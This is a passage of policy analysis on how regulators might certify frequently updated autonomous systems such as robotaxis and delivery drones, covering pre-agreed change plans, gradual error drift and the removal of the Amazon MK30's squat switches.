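Developers argue that authorities cannot recertify a system in full after each update. The parcel fleet example supports this argument, since monthly updates would keep restarting the fleet's six-month test for the SAIL IV limit. Butler and colleagues reach the same conclusion for very large fleets whose models keep changing. They propose certifying such systems through proofs about critical parts, reasoning about how the parts combine, and continuous monitoring. They estimate that this framework will take four to six years to build.

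Delaying an update can also do harm. Waymo started installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding on it, and a review lasting months would have left the faulty version in use, though a company can limit the harm by restricting the service while it waits. An authority could allow urgent corrections immediately and still require a full review of everything else.

One compromise is for the regulator and manufacturer to agree on changes beforehand. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration accepts plans in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what they could affect. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn. For cars, a UN regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited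 process for deciding whether an update affects the vehicle's approval.

A plan for the drop network might permit retraining on new photographs if the network's design and the camera stay the same and the error rate for each kind of ground stays within its own limit. A new camera, the removal of the heat sensor or flights over a new kind of suburb would need fresh approval. California already treats some robotaxi changes this way. A company must state its operational design domain when it applies, and some later changes require an amended application, according to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026).

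Even a good plan can let a system get worse gradually. Suppose each update raises the drop network's error rate by a twentieth of its current value. In a test on 10,000 gardens, the first update would raise the number of bad choices from 50 to 52 or 53, which nobody would notice. After 12 such updates, the number would be about 90. The owner can catch this by comparing each new version with both the previous version and the one the authority approved, and by setting a limit on the total change.

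Comparing error rates will not reveal changes that are dangerous only in combination. Amazon's earlier drones had metal prongs called squat switches that confirmed a landing by touch, and the MK30 did not. In that day's rain, lidar errors might not have shut down the motors if the drone had kept the switches or had not received the update. An engineer who assessed either change alone could have found it acceptable. Authorities should require a review of the whole safety case at fixed intervals, and whenever a change removes a safeguard that another part of the case relies on.
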